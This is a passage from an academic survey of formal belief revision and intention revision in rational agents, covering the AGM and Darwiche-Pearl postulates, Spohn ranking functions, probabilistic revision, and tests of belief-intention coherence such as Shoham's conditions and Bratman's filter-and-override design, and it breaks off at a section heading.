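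An agent also can't learn from the formal theory whether to revise or update. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, confirms an earlier result by Pavlos Peppas and others that, for a fixed consistent belief set, any AGM revision gives the same results as some update. The update postulates require each situation to be nearest to itself, but otherwise they barely constrain what counts as near. One permissible set of orderings makes "book on the floor, magazine on the table" the nearest alternative to "magazine on the floor, book on the table", so updating on the book's move to the floor also moves the magazine to the table. Bonanno concludes that revision is formally a special kind of update. Aravanis considers this freedom a defect and removes it with a version of Parikh's postulate, under which moving the book must leave the magazine where it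 was.

### Why a second correction needs more postulates

The woman in the earlier example believes that the train is running (t) and the meeting is today (m). She hears that the train is not running, gives up t and keeps m. Then she learns that the report was false. The six basic postulates don't guarantee that she will return to her original beliefs, though one would expect her to.

After the first revision, her beliefs leave open only one situation, in which there is no train and the meeting is today. Any ordering that puts this situation first is faithful to her new beliefs. One such ordering puts "the train is running and the meeting is not today" second. If she used it and then heard that the train was running after all, she would conclude that she had the date of the meeting wrong, even though both reports were only about the train. The basic postulates don't determine her next ordering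 or how it should relate to her last one.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this in 1997. In their theory, an agent revises an epistemic state Ψ, which includes its beliefs and whatever determines how it would revise them, such as a plausibility ordering. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore be in different states. Van Zee and colleagues, who later based their theory of intention revision on Darwiche and Pearl's theory, list the four postulates that the two added. In these postulates, α is the first piece of news, β is the second, and ≡ means that the resulting beliefs are the same.

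- **C1.** If β ⊨ α, then (Ψ ∗ α) ∗ β ≡ Ψ ∗ β. If the second report implies the first, the first makes no difference. Someone who hears that some trains are cancelled, and then that hers is, may not end up with different beliefs from someone who heard only the second report.
- **C2.** If β ⊨ ¬α, then (Ψ ∗ α) ∗ β ≡ Ψ ∗ β. If the second report contradicts the first, the first again makes no difference. This forbids the woman to change her mind about the meeting because of a false report about the train.
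- **C3.** If Ψ ∗ β ⊨ α, then (Ψ ∗ α) ∗ β ⊨ α. If β alone would have led the agent to believe α, then an agent that has already heard α may not give it up on hearing β.
- **C4.** If Ψ ∗ β ⊭ ¬α, then (Ψ ∗ α) ∗ β ⊭ ¬α. If β alone would not have led the agent to reject α, then hearing α first may not cause it to reject α on hearing β.

Each postulate corresponds to a condition on how the plausibility ordering changes when the agent learns α. C1 preserves the order among situations in which α is true, and C2 preserves the order among those in which α is false. C3 says that if a situation with α was more plausible than one without it, it remains more plausible, and C4 says the same for "at least as plausible".

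### Objections to the second postulate

Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann showed in *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* that C2 contradicts the AGM postulates if agents revise belief sets rather than epistemic states. Suppose an agent revises first by a contradiction and then by a sentence that is true in every situation. After the first revision, the agent believes every sentence, whatever it believed before. C2 requires the second revision to have the same result as it would without the first, so the agent must get its old beliefs back. But all agents have the same belief set after the first revision, so they must also have the same one after the second, even if their old beliefs differed. The argument fails for epistemic states because a state can retain information about the old beliefs even while the agent believes every sentence.

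The other objection is that C2 can make an agent give up too much in ordinary cases. Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*, imagine an agent that learns a thousand facts in one report and then discovers that one of them is wrong. By C2, it must respond as if it had never received the report, so it loses the other 999. They accept that this may be right in some cases but reject it as a general requirement.

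In a smaller version of the example, a colleague tells the woman that the train is not running and the meeting is not today. At the station she sees that the train is running. C2 requires her to go back to believing that the meeting is today. This is sensible if the colleague was making things up, but not if he heard about the train through a rumor and about the date from the chairman. Under Dalal's method, which counts changed facts, she would still believe the colleague about the date, so the method violates C2.

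*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* develops versions of recovery for repeated revision that together amount to a weaker form of C2. It also rejects C1 as too strong and keeps only C3 and C4. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* examines a conflict between the four postulates and Parikh's postulate. Even so, most later work starts from the four postulates. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) adapts them to repeated update, and *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) uses them to check a method for sequences that mix the two kinds of news. The method satisfies all four when the actions in the sequence change nothing.

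The postulates are rather weak in another respect, since they don't specify how firmly the agent should hold its latest news. In Craig Boutilier's natural revision, only the most plausible situations that fit the news move to the front, and the rest of the ordering stays as it was. Suppose the woman trusts her calendar more than the timetable, and so ranks "train and meeting" first, "meeting only" second, "train only" third and "neither" last. She learns that the train is not running, and "meeting only" moves to the front. Next she learns that the meeting is not today. The most plausible situation left is "train only", so she goes back to believing that the train is running, though she has learned nothing more about it. Natural revision satisfies all four postulates. At the other extreme, *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) describes radical revision, in which the agent accepts news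 so firmly that nothing can later dislodge it.

### Spohn's ranks

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn replaced the ordering with numbers, which record how much less plausible one situation is than another. A ranking function κ gives each situation a whole number, starting from 0 for the most plausible. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true. An agent believes a sentence when its negation has a rank above 0, and believes it more firmly the higher that rank is.

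Darwiche and Pearl used a simple rule for revising such ranks. When the agent learns α, each situation w gets a new rank κ′(w):

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(α) if α is true in w

κ′(w) = κ(w) + 1 if α is false in w

The situations that fit the news all move down by the same amount, so that the best of them reaches 0, and those that don't fit move up by 1. The table applies this rule to the woman's two reports.

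| Situation | At first | After learning that the train is not running | After learning that the report was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train running, meeting today | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Train not running, meeting today | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Train running, meeting not today | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Train not running, meeting not today | 3 | 2 | 3 |

At first "the train is not running" has rank 1, so when she learns it, the second and fourth situations drop by 1 and the other two rise by 1. "The train is running" then has rank 1, and learning that the train is running reverses every change. "The meeting is not today" has rank 2 throughout, so she never stops believing that the meeting is today.

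Ranks also avoid the odd result of natural revision. If, after the first report, she learns that the meeting is not today, she compares the last two rows of the middle column. "Neither" has rank 2 and "train only" has rank 3, so she still believes that the train is not running.

The original ranks return in this example only because "the train is not running" started at rank 1. Had it started at 5, the second report would still have restored her old beliefs, but the sentence would have ended at rank 1, leaving her much less sure that the train was running than she was before the false alarm. Repeated reports cause a similar problem. Ten announcements that the train is not running make her belief firmer each time, yet a single contrary announcement still reverses it. Spohn's own, more general rule can restore the old ranks exactly because it lets the agent choose how firmly to accept each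 report, but someone has to supply a number for that firmness.

Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez give another reason for using numbers. They show that orderings can't represent everything Darwiche and Pearl's epistemic states can contain, and propose ranking functions instead.

### Ranks and probabilities

In probability theory, the usual way to learn B is to condition on it:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

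This is undefined when P(B) is zero. If believing something means giving it probability 1, then news that contradicts a belief always has probability zero, so conditioning fails just when the agent learns it was wrong. A rank of n behaves much like a probability of about εⁿ for some tiny ε, and subtracting the rank of the news corresponds to dividing by its probability. Every situation has a finite rank, so the subtraction is possible for any consistent news.

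Several people have tried to handle such news within probability theory. Sven Ove Hansson proposed giving a full belief a probability infinitesimally less than 1. The agent treats the belief as certain, but its negation keeps a nonzero probability, so the agent can still condition on the negation if the belief proves false.

Delgrande and colleagues use ordinary probabilities and give every situation a probability above zero. Following the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, they have the agent leave open the smallest set of situations in which each is more probable than all those outside the set combined, and believe whatever is true in every situation in the set. They can't use a simple threshold, such as believing whatever has a probability above 0.9, because the agent might then believe each of two sentences but not their conjunction.

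When the agent learns α, it raises the probability of α to some number s below 1 and keeps the proportions among the α-situations, and among the others, as they were. This is Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

P′(w) = s · P(w) / P(α) if α is true in w

P′(w) = (1 − s) · P(w) / (1 − P(α)) if α is false in w

Choosing s is difficult. In one of their examples, four situations have probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, and the news is true in all but the third. At first the agent leaves the first three open, since each is more probable than the fourth. With s = 0.82, it still leaves the third open and so does not yet believe the news. With s = 0.85, it leaves only the first two open, as AGM requires. With s = 0.95, the first situation is more probable than all the others combined, and the agent comes to believe more than the news and its old beliefs imply.

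When a suitable s exists, the method satisfies the AGM postulates, adjusted so that the agent ignores contradictory news. It satisfies only weakened forms of C1 and C2, which Delgrande and colleagues think may be an advantage, given the objections to C2. But sometimes no suitable s exists. Suppose there are three situations with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the news is true in the first two. The agent leaves all three open and already gives the news a probability of 0.75. Any increase in that probability makes the first situation more probable than the other two together, so the agent can't come to believe the news without also ruling out the second situation, which is consistent with the news.

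## Finding the intentions that a corrected belief undermines

Once the woman accepts that her train is not running, her beliefs are consistent again, but her diary still lists the nine o'clock train, lunch with a friend near the other station, and the meeting. She needs to work out which of these intentions the news has undermined. An obvious test is whether she can still carry them out, given what she now believes. But some of her beliefs about the future depend on her own plans. She believed that she would be in the other city by noon only because she intended to catch the train. An agent that doesn't keep such beliefs separate from the rest can wrongly abandon a good plan.

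### The Little Nell problem

The standard example comes from a 1982 paper by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Somebody has tied a heroine called Nell to a railway track, and a train is coming. A planner called Dudley has a rule that if Nell is going to be crushed, he must remove her from the track. He knows where she is, and he is not far away. In the passage, which van Zee and colleagues quote in full, his reasoning goes round in a circle:

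1. Dudley believes that Nell is going to be crushed, so he makes a plan to remove her.
2. The plan looks sure to work, so he adds to his beliefs that he will carry it out.
3. It follows that Nell is not going to be crushed, so he gives up the belief that she is.
4. That belief was his reason for the plan, so he deletes the plan.
5. Without the plan nothing will save Nell, so he again believes that she is going to be crushed, and he returns to step 1.

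McDermott assumed that Dudley uses a program like Doyle's reason maintenance system, which drops conclusions that lose their support. The program follows its own rules correctly. The problem arises because in step 1 "Nell is going to be crushed" describes what will happen if Dudley does nothing, while in step 3 it describes what will happen given that he acts.

*AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions* (Van Zee and Doder, 2016) gives an everyday example of this mistake. An agent in Luxembourg intends to attend a conference in New York, and therefore believes that it will be in New York. If it stores this belief with its other beliefs, it may conclude that it no longer needs to attend the conference to be in New York, and drop the intention.

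### Strong and weak beliefs

Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge distinguished two kinds of belief in 2003, and in 2007 they and Wojciech Jamroga used the distinction in a theory of intention revision. A strong belief concerns the world and the available actions, and does not depend on what the agent intends to do. A weak belief is one the agent holds on the assumption that it will carry out its intentions. Van Zee and colleagues define the weak beliefs as everything that follows from the strong beliefs together with the intentions:

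WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

Here SB is the set of strong beliefs and I is the set of intentions. Each intention pairs an action a with a time t. The sentence do(a)ₜ means that the agent does a at t.

Dudley strongly believes that Nell will be crushed unless he removes her, and that he can reach her in time. These two beliefs give him a reason to plan to remove her. Combining this plan with his strong beliefs gives him the weak belief that Nell will be safe. He consults only his strong beliefs to check whether he still has a reason for the plan. He still strongly believes that she will be crushed unless he acts, so he keeps the plan and doesn't cycle between dropping it and forming it again.

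He can still use the weak belief to plan further ahead, for instance to take Nell to a doctor. If he later abandons the rescue, he works out his weak beliefs again without it and no longer believes that she will be safe. If he learns that the driver has stopped the train, he gains a strong belief that Nell will survive whatever he does, so he no longer has a reason to rescue her. His earlier weak belief that she would be safe did not remove that reason, because it depended on his plan to rescue her.

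A change in strong beliefs can change an agent's intentions, but a change in intentions affects only weak beliefs. This asymmetry rules out wishful thinking, in which an agent treats its intention as evidence about the world. It also allows one corrected belief to undermine several intentions in a plan. In van Zee and Doder's example, an agent intends to attend a conference in New York and to visit a colleague while it is there. When it learns that its flight is cancelled, it drops the intention to attend the conference. It then loses the weak belief that it will be in New York, so it may have to drop the visit too.

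Cohen and Levesque had dealt with Little Nell differently in 1990. In their theory, an agent has a persistent goal only if it believes the goal has not yet been achieved, and it gives the goal up if it comes to believe that the goal has been achieved or never will be. Dudley believes only that Nell will be safe later, so he keeps his goal. He still needs to mark which of his beliefs depend on the plan, so that he can withdraw them if the plan falls through.

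### Shoham's four conditions

Most later work builds on a test from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009) treats intention revision as a database management problem. A planner decides what to do, by methods the theory leaves open, and stores its beliefs in one database and its intentions in another. Each database must stay consistent, both internally and with the other. Shoham later helped develop the calendar application Timeful, which Google bought in 2015, and he saw a direct link between the paper and the company's success.

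Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, list four conditions that he placed on the databases:

1. The agent's beliefs are consistent.
2. The agent intends at most one action for any given moment.
3. If the agent intends an action, it believes that the action's effects will follow.
4. If the agent intends an action, it does not believe that the action's preconditions are false.

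The third condition would bring back the Little Nell problem if "believes" meant "strongly believes". Shoham proposed marking such beliefs as dependent on an intention, so that the agent can withdraw them if it drops the intention.

The third and fourth conditions treat effects and preconditions differently. Someone who intends to take the train to Paris tomorrow must believe that she will then be in Paris. She need not believe that there are tickets left, as long as she doesn't believe that they have sold out. If I(a) means that the agent intends a, and B(p) that it believes p, the fourth condition is

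I(a) implies ¬B(¬pre(a))

and not the stronger "I(a) implies B(pre(a))". An agent with no information about tickets satisfies the first but not the second.

Shoham's reason was that planners often don't establish all the preconditions of their actions until they finish planning, and sometimes not even then. He wrote of them, "Adopting an optimistic stance, they feel free to add intended actions". The stronger condition would also be unreasonable for people, because a researcher who intends to present a paper at next year's conference would already have to believe that she will finish it and that the reviewers will accept it.

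Van Zee and colleagues treat a precondition as enough to make an action possible but not as necessary for it. The traveler can therefore believe that she will go to Paris by train without believing that she will have a ticket. This suits a planner that has yet to work out the details, but it departs from the ordinary sense of "precondition", something that must be true for the action to be possible. They mention a stricter version of their logic in which a precondition is both necessary and sufficient.

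### Bratman's stricter demand

Shoham's conditions cover Bratman's requirement that intentions be jointly achievable, but not his requirement that an agent intend the necessary means to its ends. If Bratman has decided to fly home on Sunday but not how to get to the airport, the second requirement means he has to work that out before Sunday evening, while Shoham's conditions don't require him to correct anything until he comes to believe that he can't get there.

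Van Zee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a household robot called Bobby. Bobby has to cook dinner for seven o'clock, and the shop closes at five. To keep its schedule free, it puts off the shopping until the last moment. An open bridge then delays it, and it reaches the shop minutes after closing time. Until the delay, Bobby satisfied Shoham's fourth condition, because it had no belief that conflicted with its intention to cook.

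The weaker test, which flags an intention only when the agent learns that no means of achieving it exists, is probably the right one for finding intentions that a corrected belief has undermined. An agent that hasn't settled on a means may still find one, so it has nothing to correct until it learns that none exists. But an agent that relied on this test alone would often discover its problems too late.

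### A test that was too easy to pass

In 2010 Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham turned the conditions into a formal test. They represented the future as a set of possible courses of events, each of which fixes what is true and what the agent does at every moment. Beliefs and intentions cohere, on their definition, if the agent considers possible at least one course of events on which the preconditions of all its intended actions hold:

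Cohere*(I) = ◇ ⋀ pre(a)ₜ, for all (a, t) in I

The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that", and ⋀ joins all the preconditions with "and".

Van Zee and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent can pass this test when it should fail. Their robot intends to fetch the newspaper, bring it to its owner and then make breakfast. On the course of events that the robot expects, the precondition for bringing the newspaper is false. But on another course, all three preconditions hold and the robot does none of the three things. The definition doesn't require the agent to take the intended actions on the course in question, so this second course is enough for the robot to pass.

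A preliminary version of the 2016 paper, van Zee and Doder's *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, gives a clearer case. An agent intends to go to a workshop and then to a conference, but has the money for only one. If it stays at home during the workshop, it can afford the workshop when it starts and, having spent nothing, can still afford the conference later. Both preconditions hold on that course of events, so the two intentions pass the test even though the agent knows it can't carry out both.

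The 2010 theory also wrongly counted some beliefs about what the agent will do as independent of its intentions. Van Zee and Doder imagine that the agent in Luxembourg believes it will attend a conference in The Hague, intends to attend the one in New York, and believes it can't do both. The agent passes the test, because it can meet the precondition for New York. Yet its weak beliefs are contradictory, since they imply both that it will attend the conference in The Hague and that it won't. Because the truth of the belief about The Hague depends on what the agent does, Van Zee and Doder restrict strong beliefs to what is possible or unavoidable, such as "I can attend the conference in The Hague" or "I can't attend both".

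### A flaw in the logic

The logic behind the 2010 test had a separate problem. One of its axioms stated that if the precondition of an action holds at a certain time, the agent may possibly do the action at that time:

pre(a)ₜ → ◇do(a)ₜ

Suppose the woman stood on the platform at nine, with the train in front of her, and let it leave. The precondition for catching it held at nine, but at ten no course of events consistent with what has already happened includes her catching it. The axiom is therefore false at ten, because ◇, evaluated at ten, refers to what is possible then, while the precondition refers to nine.

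Replacing the axiom would not have been enough. Van Zee and colleagues proved that no system of finite axioms, rules and proofs can derive everything that follows in this logic. Their proof uses an infinite set containing, for every moment, the sentence that p is true then and the sentence that p might be false then. These sentences can't all be true together. Whichever moment is the present, some of them concern the past, and if p was true at a past moment, it can no longer turn out false.

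Any finite part of the set, however, can be true, because we can choose a present earlier than all the moments it mentions, so that everything in it concerns an open future. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so a finite proof of a contradiction from the whole set would also be a proof from some finite part. Since every finite part can be true, no such proof exists.

The new logic fixes this by specifying when a possibility exists, so ◇ₜ means "it is possible at time t that". At nine it was possible for the woman to catch the train, but by ten it no longer is. With this change, van Zee and colleagues found a sound and complete set of axioms.

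In the 2015 version, they also replaced the test. The agent now adds to its weak beliefs the assumption that all the preconditions of its intended actions hold, then checks the result for consistency. The newspaper robot now fails. But the new test no longer covers alternative courses of events, which they thought "seems quite strong", and they wanted to look for other versions.

### Preconditions for whole sequences of actions

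The case of the workshop and the conference suggests a better repair. The agent can afford either event but not both, so checking one precondition at a time will not reveal the conflict. Van Zee and Doder therefore introduced preconditions for sequences of actions, and van Zee and colleagues kept them in their 2020 theory. If the precondition for "a and then b" holds, there is a course of events in which the agent does a and can then do b.

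They illustrate the definition with Bobby, who would like to buy food and cleaning equipment but can afford only one. The table shows two of the courses of events that Bobby considers possible.

| Course of events | Can Bobby afford food at time 0? | Can Bobby afford equipment at time 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Bobby waits, then buys equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Bobby buys food, then cooks | Yes | No |

Under the 2010 test, Bobby can coherently intend to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, because both answers in the first row are "yes". Under the 2020 test it cannot, because it believes that the precondition for the sequence "buy food, buy equipment" is false. Buying food and then cooking passes both tests.

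Agents often leave gaps between their intended actions, and the definition has to allow for whatever they might do in the meantime. If the first intended action is at time t₁ and the last at tₙ, then

Cohere(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ pre(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) at t₁

The sequence covers every moment from t₁ to tₙ. It contains the intended actions at their intended times, and ⋁ ("or") runs over every way of filling the other moments. For example, if the only actions are a and b, and the agent intends a at time 1 and b at time 3, then Cohere(I) is the sentence that either "a, a, b" or "a, b, b" is possible from time 1. The agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent if its strong beliefs do not imply that Cohere(I) is false. This keeps Shoham's asymmetry, because the agent need not believe that any of the sequences is possible. Van Zee and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent, its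 weak beliefs are consistent.

A program can always carry out the test, because the sentences mention finitely many moments and only finitely many courses of events are possible up to the last one. This may take a long time, since ten available actions and six free moments already give a million sequences to check.

The free moments cause another difficulty. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, but still can't afford both unless it robs a bank at time 1. The intentions are coherent because the robbery would make both purchases possible. If robbing a bank is the only action at time 1 that would do so, Bobby weakly believes that it will rob one, though it never formed that intention.

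Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will not rob a bank under any circumstances, or removing robbery from its list of actions. Either would work in this case, but the first is an awkward use of a strong belief. Strong beliefs are supposed to describe what is possible whatever the agent decides, and Bobby is able to rob a bank. Bobby might also revise the belief later, as van Zee and colleagues acknowledge, and robbery would then become an option again.

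The 2020 test still doesn't detect an intention that has lost its purpose, such as the woman's intention to catch the train once she learns that the meeting was yesterday. Van Zee and Doder say the natural next step for their theory is to add goals, partly so that an agent could replace a failed intention instead of only discarding it.

When a set of intentions fails the test, the agent learns only that it can't carry out all of them. It needs further rules to decide which to drop and, because the test takes time, a policy on when to run it.

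### When success is a matter of chance

So far, the result of every action has been certain. In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024) extend the test to actions with uncertain results. They describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. A policy gives an action for every sequence of states the agent might pass through, up to a fixed number of steps. An intention can now be either an action or any outcome over time, such as being at a concert tomorrow.

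It would be too strict to require a policy that is certain to succeed, and too lax to accept one that might succeed by a fluke. Motamed and colleagues therefore use a threshold θ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Beliefs φ and intentions Φ are θ-coherent if there is an environment compatible with φ, and a policy π in it, such that

P_π(Φ) > θ

where P_π(Φ) is the probability that the agent achieves all its intentions by following π.

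In their example, Theo intends to go to an obscure band's concert tomorrow. He has $5, the price of a ticket. If he goes to the ticket office today, he has at least a 90 per cent chance of getting in. If he stays at home, he has at most a 1 per cent chance, because the venue sometimes posts free tickets to people. He would also like to buy a $5 beer tomorrow. Motamed and colleagues set the threshold at 5 per cent.

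Theo's friend Stan then calls to say that the band has become famous overnight. Theo now believes that if he goes to the ticket office, his chance of getting in is at most 1 per cent. The table gives his best chance of success before and after the call.

| Intention | Best chance before the call | Best chance after the call | Result at a threshold of 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the concert | At least 90% | At most 1% | Passes before, fails after |
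| Buy a beer | 100% | 100% | Passes both times |
| Do both | At most 1% | At most 1% | Fails both times |

He can't rely on doing both, because a ticket from the office would use up his money. Only a free ticket would leave him enough for the beer. So if he commits to buying a beer before the call, he has to give up the concert. After the call, he has to give it up in any case.

The threshold also affects his weak beliefs. Motamed and colleagues let Theo weakly believe whatever is true in every successful outcome of every policy with more than a 5 per cent chance of success. Before the call, only the ticket office qualifies as a way to get to the concert, so he weakly believes that he will have no money left tomorrow. This seems right, and it lets him avoid planning to spend the same $5 twice.

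After the call, Theo's intention fails only if he still believes that free tickets are rare, because Stan's news concerns only the ticket office. The postulates for belief revision don't guarantee that he keeps this belief. They permit an agent to discard all its old beliefs when news contradicts any of them. An agent that did so would have no opinion about free tickets. Its beliefs would be compatible with an environment in which the venue sends them to everybody, so it could go on intending to attend. In general, the less an agent believes, the more easily its intentions pass, because Shoham requires only the absence of a contrary belief. One favorable environment that the agent has not ruled out is enough.

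### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is zero, any policy with some chance of success is acceptable. Theo could intend to go to the concert and buy a beer, counting on a free ticket, and he would still intend to go after Stan's call. He would also lose the weak belief that he will be out of money, since staying at home would count as a way of getting to the concert, and a free ticket would leave him with his $5. A threshold of zero therefore makes his plans unrealistic and his predictions about them less informative.

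A high threshold, by contrast, can rule out good plans. If Theo put his chance at the ticket office at exactly 90 per cent, he could not intend to go under a threshold of 95 per cent, even though most people would consider the plan a good one. Motamed and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to whoever applies the theory, because they say it depends on the problem and the kind of agent. Their example gives little guidance, because any threshold of 1 per cent or more produces the same three results in the table.

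The right threshold may also depend on how many intentions the agent has, because it applies to all of them together and the probability of achieving them all falls as their number grows. If an agent's intentions are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of achieving all of them is about 53 per cent for six and 48 per cent for seven. With a threshold of 50 per cent, adding the seventh makes the whole set incoherent, though nothing is wrong with any single intention. At Theo's threshold of 5 per cent, this happens with the twenty-ninth. Someone with a full diary can reasonably expect something in it to go wrong, but that doesn't mean she should cancel an appointment now.

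A single threshold also applies regardless of what is at stake. Suppose Dudley has a 4 per cent chance of reaching Nell before the train does. With a threshold of 5 per cent, his intention to rescue her fails the test, as would Theo's intention to attend the concert at the same odds. Theo can reasonably give up on the concert, but Dudley should still try to reach Nell. A designer could set a lower threshold for rescues than for concerts, but that choice would depend on the value of the outcome, which neither the agent's beliefs nor its intentions record.

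## Deciding whether to reconsider an intention

Once the woman knows that her train is not running, she has to give up her plan to catch it. Most news is less decisive. She may hear that the train will be crowded, that a coach costs half as much, or that one member of the committee can't come. Any of these might be a good reason to change her plan, but she would have to think it through again to find out. That takes time, and the coach may sell out while she is thinking. She has also booked a cab and arranged for a colleague to meet her, both based on the nine o'clock train, so whenever she reconsiders the train she has to reconsider those arrangements too.

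In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani separates reconsidering an intention from revising it. Suppose a woman in Washington has booked a train and a hotel to see a musical in New York, and then a favorite singer announces a concert in Washington. She first has to decide whether to think about the trip again. She has to decide what to do about the hotel only if she does think again and chooses the concert.

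### A filter and an override

Bratman and colleagues designed an agent that ignores most alternatives to its plans. One part generates ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and another generates new options when the surroundings change. A filter then discards every option that conflicts with an existing plan, and the agent deliberates only about the rest.

Suppose a colleague offers the woman a seat in a car that leaves at half past nine. She can't take both the car and the train, so the filter discards the offer and she goes on packing. If the railway then cancels the train, her plan to attend the meeting no longer includes a way to get there. Taking the car no longer conflicts with her plans, so she considers the offer.

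The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a program can do quickly. A filter this simple may let through some options that conflict with the agent's plans and block others that don't.

The agent would miss too much if it never considered a conflicting option, so a second mechanism, the override, runs alongside the filter. It lists conditions under which the agent will consider an option despite the conflict. When one of them is met, the agent weighs the new option against its existing intention, which it may still keep. Bratman and colleagues call the agent cautious when the override fires and bold when it does not. They illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out with a new picture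 tube to replace the one in a faulty display.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| She could repair the old tube, which would be slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because deciding took longer than the improvement was worth |
| She could repair the old tube, but it will soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, because she would have done the same without thinking |
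| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would keep her from important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case Rosie installs the worse tube, but Bratman and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in her design. They also argue that no override can avoid every bad outcome. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever she might save one, though she will then sometimes waste time on a tube that is about to fail. A perfect override would fire only when deliberation would produce a worthwhile change. But then the agent could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option whenever the override fired.

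Bratman and colleagues did not specify what triggers the override. In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested the design in a simulated world where agents collect points. They triggered the override when the new option was worth at least a set number of points more than the current one. Cariani objects that this works only where there are points to compare. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would involve most of the work of deliberation, so the override would take nearly as much thinking as it is meant to save.

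He proposes comparing only features that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. The override fires if, for at least one such feature i,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

where dᵢ measures how good an option is in that respect and τᵢ is a threshold for that feature. Suppose the woman's thresholds are $20 for price and 30 minutes for travel time. A coach that is $25 cheaper makes her think again. A coach that is $15 cheaper and 20 minutes faster does not, though she might like it better overall. Cariani has not yet compared his rule with others in simulations.

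Both versions of the override require a new option, but a corrected belief may not bring one. When the woman learns that the meeting was yesterday, she has no new option that conflicts with taking the train. Bratman and colleagues acknowledge that a complete design would need a way to monitor old plans as beliefs change, and they list this as an open problem.

### Conditions for giving up a goal

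Cohen and Levesque instead defined which changes of belief end a commitment. As in the Little Nell case, an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. The woman therefore drops her goal of catching the nine o'clock train once she believes that she has caught it or that it isn't running. If she learns that the meeting was yesterday, she has to keep the goal, because she can still catch the train.

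To allow for such cases, Cohen and Levesque added a version of the definition with an escape clause. The agent holds the goal relative to a further condition q, and may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. If the woman's goal of catching the train is relative to "the meeting is today", she can drop it when she learns that the meeting is not today.

The clause gives the right result here only because q was the right condition. Cohen and Levesque put no limit on what q may be. If q were "I still feel like going", she could drop the goal on a whim and it would still count as persistent. The definition also doesn't specify how often she should check q, so she could spend all morning confirming that the meeting is still today.

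Rao and Georgeff defined three kinds of commitment in 1991. In the definitions below, φ is what the agent intends to bring about, B means "the agent believes that", G means "the agent has the goal that", and ◇φ means that φ can still come about.

- **Blind:** the agent keeps the intention until B(φ).
- **Single-minded:** the agent keeps it until B(φ) or ¬B(◇φ).
- **Open-minded:** the agent keeps it until B(φ) or ¬G(◇φ).

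A blind agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops it when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent also drops it when it no longer has the goal. The table applies these definitions to the woman's intention to catch the nine o'clock train.

| What she learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is not running | Keeps the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
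| The meeting was yesterday | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it if she gives up the goal |
| The meeting was never worth attending | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it if she gives up the goal |

Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that it can achieve what it intends, so the blind agent in the first row can keep her intention only by refusing to believe that the train is cancelled. Their "until" also implies that the condition is met at some point, so she will eventually believe that she caught the train, even though it never ran.

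The second row depends on how one describes the intention. If the single-minded woman intends to attend the meeting, she drops that intention as soon as she learns that it was yesterday, since she can no longer attend. But if catching the train is a separate intention, she keeps it. The open-minded woman can drop both, but the definition doesn't specify when she ought to give up a goal, and it also allows her to lose interest in the meeting for no reason.

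In 1995 Georgeff and Rao addressed a gap in theories of intention. From a description that lists only some of an agent's intentions, we can't conclude that the agent will keep an intention it still believes possible, though one would expect it to do so by default. For example, we may know that a woman intends to catch a train, but she might have another intention we don't know about, and the next piece of news could bring the two into conflict. We therefore can't conclude that she will still intend to catch the train an hour from now. Georgeff and Rao solved this by using an operator that states everything the agent intends, which let them show that an intention persists when the agent's new beliefs leave it possible.

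None of these definitions specifies how often an agent should check whether it may stop. A single-minded agent could check after every step or only at the end of its plan. Checking can take a lot of computation, especially if the agent wants to know whether its intentions are still the best available and not merely possible. How often to check is partly an empirical question, which computer scientists have tried to answer by simulation.

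### Bold and cautious agents on a grid

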